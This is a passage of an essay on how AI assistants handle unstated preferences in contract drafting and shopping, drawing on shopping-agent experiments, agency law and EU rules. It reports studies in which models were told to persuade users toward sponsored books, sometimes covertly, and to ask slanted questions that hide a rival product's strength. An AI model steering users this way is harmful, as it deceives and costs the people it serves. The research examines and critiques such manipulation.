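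The assistant also has to decide which side the draft favours. A draft for the seller might require payment before delivery and limit what the seller owes if the tables are faulty. One for the hotel might give it a month to inspect the tables and a discount if they arrive late. A lawyer knows which side the client is on, but the assistant has only the words "to a hotel", which suggest but don't prove that the user is the seller. Asking "Are you the buyer or the seller?" takes a few seconds, and the answer affects nearly every important clause.

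If the assistant can't ask, it can keep close to the terms the law would supply if the contract said nothing, such as payment on delivery. A cap on the seller's liability is different, because it takes away a right the hotel would otherwise have. Even a user who is the seller may not want such a cap if they hope to furnish the hotel's other branches. How hard to bargain is a question about the client's objectives, which Rule 1.2 leaves to the client.

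The American Bar Association's Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to promptly raise any decision that needs the client's informed consent, and to explain matters "to the extent reasonably necessary to permit the client to make informed decisions". According to the official comments, a lawyer who has time should go through all the important provisions of a proposed deal before the client agrees to it, but doesn't normally have to describe the negotiating strategy in detail.

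An assistant can use the rule to decide what to put in a note above the draft. A lawyer would explain the governing law, the missing price and the cap on liability, but not how the clauses are numbered. The assistant could write: "I've drafted this for you as the seller, under English law. I've left the price blank for you to fill in. Clause 8 limits what you'd owe for faulty tables, and the hotel may object to it." A user who works for the hotel would see from the first sentence that they need a different draft.

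## Shopping: the missing preference and the seller's interest

An assistant can guess more freely when it shops than when it explains the law, because the user has less to lose. Someone whose assistant orders the wrong headphones can usually return them, and at worst loses what they cost. A tenant who relies on the wrong country's deadline may lose a claim for good.

Shopping is harder in other respects. The assistant can't look up the right answer, as it can in a statute or on a medicine label, because the best pair of headphones depends on what the buyer likes, and buyers differ widely. A seller may also profit from the assistant's guess. A headphone maker would gladly pay to have an assistant choose its product, whereas nobody gains if a tenant in Leeds reads the law of Washington State.

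### Buying a pair of headphones

Suppose a user writes only "Buy me headphones" and has given the assistant a way to pay. The request leaves at least these gaps:

| Gap | Default | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| New or used | New | Assume it silently |
| Quantity | One pair | Assume it silently |
| Connection | Wireless, with a socket for a cable | State it |
| Style | Over-ear | State it, or suggest earbuds if a saved note says the user runs |
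| Colour | Black | State it |
| Price | None that suits most buyers | Get approval before paying |
| Seller and return terms | A shop with free returns | Get approval before paying |
| Delivery address | The saved one | Show it before paying |

Most people who want second-hand headphones would say so. The choice between wired and wireless matters little, because many wireless headphones also accept a cable and will work with an old stereo as well as a phone. Style and colour are matters of taste, so the assistant may easily guess wrong. But it has to check with the user before it pays anyway, and reading the style and colour in the same message takes only a few more seconds.

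Price is the hardest preference to guess. Headphones sell for £10 to £500 or more, and many people don't know what they want to spend until they see what more money buys. So a comparison is more useful than asking "What's your budget?" The assistant could write: "I suggest these black wireless over-ear headphones at £79, with free returns for 30 days. A £35 pair from the same shop has no noise cancelling. Shall I order the £79 pair to your home address?"

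Even when returns are free, this message is worth the user's time. Suppose returning a pair takes 20 minutes and the assistant guesses right six times in ten. Buying without checking then wastes eight minutes on average, while reading and answering the message takes about one. But if a user regularly buys the same toothpaste and the assistant is right 98 times in 100, checking each order would save only 24 seconds on average, less time than the message takes. The user would do better to approve the repeat orders once.

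Whether a user can return a mistaken purchase depends partly on where they live and what they bought. In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. They lose that right once they open goods sealed for hygiene reasons, and shops may rely on this exception for earbuds. The United States has no general equivalent. An assistant that isn't sure of the user's taste should therefore prefer a seller that accepts returns of opened headphones, even if the pair costs a few pounds more.

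### Approval for a trip to London

OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example of a larger purchase. A user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18, with flights from San Francisco, ground transport and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The user tells the assistant to "go ahead and book everything" through a saved travel account. In the approved reply, the assistant still sets out its plan and asks before it books. It plans to reserve three hotel nights, spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours, and it assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights.

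The non-stop flight is a default that most users would want, and the assistant states it clearly. The $4,000 limit is more puzzling, since the user never mentioned a budget and OpenAI doesn't explain where the figure comes from. The trip may cost less, but a user who doesn't know what such a trip should cost may accept the figure because it is there, as people often do with defaults. If the assistant also gave likely prices for the flights and hotel, the user could better judge the limit.

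The plan also assumes that the user wants to arrive in London on March 15. Flights from San Francisco normally land the next day, so the user would have to leave on March 14. Someone who meant to leave home on the 15th could approve "arriving in London March 15" without noticing the mistake. The wording "leaving San Francisco on March 14" would make it obvious.

OpenAI calls the agreement a *scope of autonomy*. It sets what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask, and it expires after a set time. The assistant must keep to it even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If the limit is $4,000 and the best itinerary costs $4,020, the assistant has to ask before spending the extra $20. Likewise, if a user has approved up to £80 for headphones, the assistant should ask before buying an excellent pair at £84.

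A user can approve a whole travel plan at once instead of confirming the flights, hotel and taxis separately. That approval protects the user only if the plan contains the choices that matter. A user who approves a pair of headphones sees its price and colour, but not the hundreds of pairs the assistant passed over.

### What shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues studied how agents choose among products by building a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). The shop offers an agent eight products of one kind, such as mousepads or toothpaste. They told the agent that the shopper had specified no particular requirements and asked it to judge what would work well for "a typical person", which is in effect a request for a majority default.

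In each trial, the researchers shuffled the eight products and randomly altered their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also labelled between one and four products "Sponsored", gave one the shop's "Overall Pick" endorsement, and put a low-stock warning on another. Because they assigned positions and labels at random, they could separate the effect of a label or a position from that of the product's quality.

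They then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a purchase. If an agent buys a product with probability π, and a feature has an estimated effect β, the new probability is

π′ = πe^β / (1 − π + πe^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of the Overall Pick label was 1.06. A product that the agent would otherwise buy 10 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The label nearly triples the odds to about 2.9 to 9, which is a probability of 24.3 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the three models in the 2025 experiments, starting from 10 percent.

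| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10 percent higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Overall Pick label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Sponsored label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Moved from the second row to the first | 27% | 24% | 14% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as most shoppers would, but the strength of these preferences is harder to defend. For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star offset a 67 percent higher price, so it would have been about equally likely to buy $80 headphones rated 4.5 or $134 headphones rated 4.6. Few people would pay $54 more for that difference, and a user who saw only the final choice wouldn't know they had paid extra for it.

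The models were less likely to choose sponsored products, but advertisers usually get a better position along with the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 to 27 percent, and adding the label would have lowered it only to 25 percent, so a seller would still have gained a lot by paying for the top row.

Stating a preference changed the choices considerably. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and put price first, a price cut of 10 percent raised the odds of a purchase by 81 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 101 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165 percent for GPT-4.1. The Overall Pick label lost nearly all its influence. A user who adds "as cheap as possible" to a request therefore removes much of the shop's influence over the choice.

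Choices also changed when a company updated its model. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. The researchers offered both versions the same products, changing only the positions. The most frequently chosen lamp and toilet paper changed, and one smartwatch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview was slightly biased against the top row, while the finished version was biased towards it. In a separate check, the finished version's bias towards the top row grew between August and September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the same weeks.

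Typical shoppers had not changed in those weeks, so at least one version of Gemini must have been a poor guide to what they want. The latest version of the research adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These are better at simple tasks with a clearly best product, but the effects of position still vary between them, and they still avoid sponsored products and favour those the shop endorses. All these models are now about a year old or more, so the exact figures may not hold for today's assistants.

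### A preference for the top row

Price and ratings can at least support a guess about what the user wants, but none of the four sources of defaults supports choosing a product by its position on the screen. Headphones in the top row are no more likely to fit the user's phone, so position gives no base rate. The researchers placed the products at random, so position also didn't indicate what most people want or what this user likes. And a competent personal shopper wouldn't choose a product because of where it was displayed.

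When a real shop lists its best-selling or best-reviewed products first, a high position is some evidence that most buyers like them. A sensible agent would give position some weight, but less once it had read the ratings and sales figures, and less still if sellers could pay for a better position. The models in ACES didn't behave like this. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to buy a certain product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. The top left corner gave only half that increase, even though a shop that ranks its products normally puts the best one there.

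Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly change its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so users probably can't remove the effect with a careful request. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, so it doesn't seem to come from how the models process a page visually.

Other research suggests that the problem is less general than these results imply. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that, on average, models recommended the fifth hotel in a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Position made little difference to most models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected choices mainly when models used less reasoning effort. A company that saves money by reducing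 its shopping agent's reasoning effort may therefore make the agent easier for sellers to influence.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that a shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65 percent when the other differences between the products gave the agent little basis for choosing. Breaking a tie by position doesn't harm the buyer if the products are equally good. But it gives sellers a reason to pay for first place, and they can cover that cost by raising their prices.

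*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated what might happen if a platform and its sellers learned to exploit such habits. Six sellers offered products of different quality to an agent with built-in biases. The platform could rank products by quality or by what sellers paid, and the sellers could adjust their descriptions and bids. When both sides learned from experience what made money, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37.1 percent compared with a fair market. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, consumer surplus rose by 9.6 percent, because the better sellers could afford the better descriptions.

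The simulation used neither people nor live models, and it assumed a large position effect based partly on ACES. The loss would probably be much smaller for agents like most of those in the hotel study. Its more useful finding is that the platform's ranking caused most of the harm. If that holds in real markets, a rule about what platforms may sell will protect buyers better than a rule about how sellers describe their goods.

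The wording of a listing can still affect what a model buys. In ACES, a second model rewrote the title of one seller's mousepad using only its real features, and GPT-4.1 then bought it 21.8 percentage points more often. Most such rewrites had no significant effect.

### When the assistant promotes a product

In these experiments, a seller influenced the agent from outside, but the company that runs an assistant can also instruct it to favour a seller. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each person browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. Without telling participants, the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20 percent of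 the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on a randomly assigned model, either Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, or one of the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. For some of these people, the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally. For the rest, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

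| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion that the model tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, with no significant difference among the five models. The share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, which could be due to chance. The results are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat, but more than half the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

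Only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias with open persuasion, and only 14.6 percent with hidden persuasion. The last column gives the share of the books a person named that really were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Those who noticed open persuasion usually knew which books the model had promoted. But most users can't be expected to correct a slanted recommendation, because they don't know it is slanted.

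After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion created real conviction, since people who had merely given in to the model should have been more likely to take the money. Another explanation is that the measure was too blunt to detect a disappointing choice, because most people in every group valued their book at less than a dollar. Nobody had read their book yet either, and a persuasive description could raise a book's value to a buyer until they have read some of it.

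When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion. It fell by 3.2 points where the chat had only shown sponsored books first, and hardly at all among people who had used the search page. Most people who had kept a book still kept it, but some evidently cared how they had come to choose it.

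The experiment is also limited as evidence of harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were, on average, as good as the rest. In a real shop, the seller most willing to pay for promotion may be one with a poor product and a large profit margin. The same persuasion could then harm buyers much more.

### Questions that favour a seller

Asking the user doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because the choice of question can still favour a seller even when the user's answer decides the purchase. Li (2026) shows how in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using only simulated shoppers with invented preferences.

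In one example, an assistant is choosing between two pairs of headphones, both within the shopper's budget and each with three scores out of ten. The feature names below are partly invented to make the example easier to follow.

| | Price | Sound | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Pair B (sponsored) | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The value of a pair to the shopper is the sum of each score, divided by ten and multiplied by how much the shopper cares about that feature, minus the extra price divided by 400. Suppose the shopper gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10. Pair A is then worth

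0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760.

Pair B is worth 0.552 before the price difference and about 0.525 after it. A is clearly better for this shopper.

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends B, which is more comfortable. The two pairs have the same battery life, and the question left out the only feature on which A is better. Another shopper, who cares most about comfort, would give the same answer and rightly get B. Someone reading the transcript couldn't tell which shopper had been badly served.

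Li then compared three ways of instructing a model to ask its question, across 40 cases. A separate model, which was not told which product was sponsored, made the recommendation. When the model asking the question had a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases. The share was the same when Li told the questioner that the platform would profit from one product but that the questioner should remain helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70 percent. This left the shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

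A mild commercial incentive did not make the model ask slanted questions. The harmful effect appeared only when the model was instructed to omit something important. The test also used one simple template with two products, so it can't show how often real assistants do this. But it does show that a company could influence recommendations even if it kept sponsorship out of them entirely.

An automatic judge approved all 20 slanted conversations it reviewed when it checked whether the recommendation fitted the shopper's answer. When it checked whether the question covered the real trade-off, it flagged all 20. An auditor therefore has to examine the assistant's questions as well as its recommendations. For the headphones, a fair question would be "Which matters more, sound or comfort?", because the two pairs differ in those features.

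### Loyalty and paid ranking

Under section 8.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent, such as a personal shopper, must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Section 8.11 also requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties, unless a higher duty to someone else prevents it. Unless the client knows the material facts and agrees, a shopper may not take £10 from a shop for each pair of headphones sold there.

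American law doesn't treat an AI assistant as an agent, but these duties are a useful standard for the companies that run one. By that standard, a company should disclose its commission and how widely the assistant searched. A user who asks for headphones will probably assume that the assistant looked widely, and would want to know if it considered only three shops that pay to take part. A loyal assistant would also ask the question that best helps the user choose between products, even if another question would earn the company more.

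The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One of them, in point 11a of Annex I, is giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so a list of headphones in a chat could well count.

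The rule is harder to apply in other cases. If a user writes "buy me headphones" and the assistant proposes a single pair, there may be no search results in the ordinary sense. A seller who pays for a slanted question hasn't clearly paid for a higher ranking either, though Li notes that researchers have already studied how to auction sponsored questions. The directive's general ban on misleading omissions might still apply. Even a company that labels its sponsored products can meet the rule while its assistant persuades people as effectively as in the book experiment.

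OpenAI's rules forbid its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, and neither users nor developers can override this. In one example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is short of money and wonders about upgrading for coding hints and help with emails. The approved reply explains that the free plan may be enough, while the bad reply urges the user to upgrade. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rule as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

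Shops that build on these models have more freedom. OpenAI gives the example of a store called Acme, which tells its assistant to steer customers towards Acme's products. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant declines a request for a competitor's product and offers something similar from Acme. Customers expect this in Acme's own shop, as they would from its staff, but not from a general assistant they have asked to search the whole market. The same instruction would mislead them there unless the assistant disclosed it.

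### Advertising and free access

The companies' first argument for advertising is that language models are expensive to run, and Salvi and colleagues note that use has outpaced revenue. Advertising can fund access for people who can't afford a subscription, as it has long funded web search. Without that money, a company might offer these users a weaker model or none at all. A student who buys headphones once every few years could sensibly prefer a free assistant with advertisements to a monthly bill, and a label lets users see which suggestions a seller has paid for.

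The book experiment partly supports this case. Placing sponsored books near the top of the search page had no clear effect on what people chose, even without a label. Advertisements outside the assistant's answer may therefore do little harm. The evidence is much less favourable to advertising in which the assistant itself recommends the sponsor's product, because labelling those recommendations did little to protect people.

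Companies may find it hard to keep advertising separate from the assistant's answer. Persuasion won sponsors about 41 more choices per 100 people than random choice would have, while placement on the search page won them about two more. An advertiser who pays for each sale would therefore have good reason to offer far more for persuasion. But free access requires only enough advertising revenue, which a labelled advertisement beside the answer might provide. A company that lets sponsors shape the answer would need to show that the separate advertisement couldn't cover the cost.
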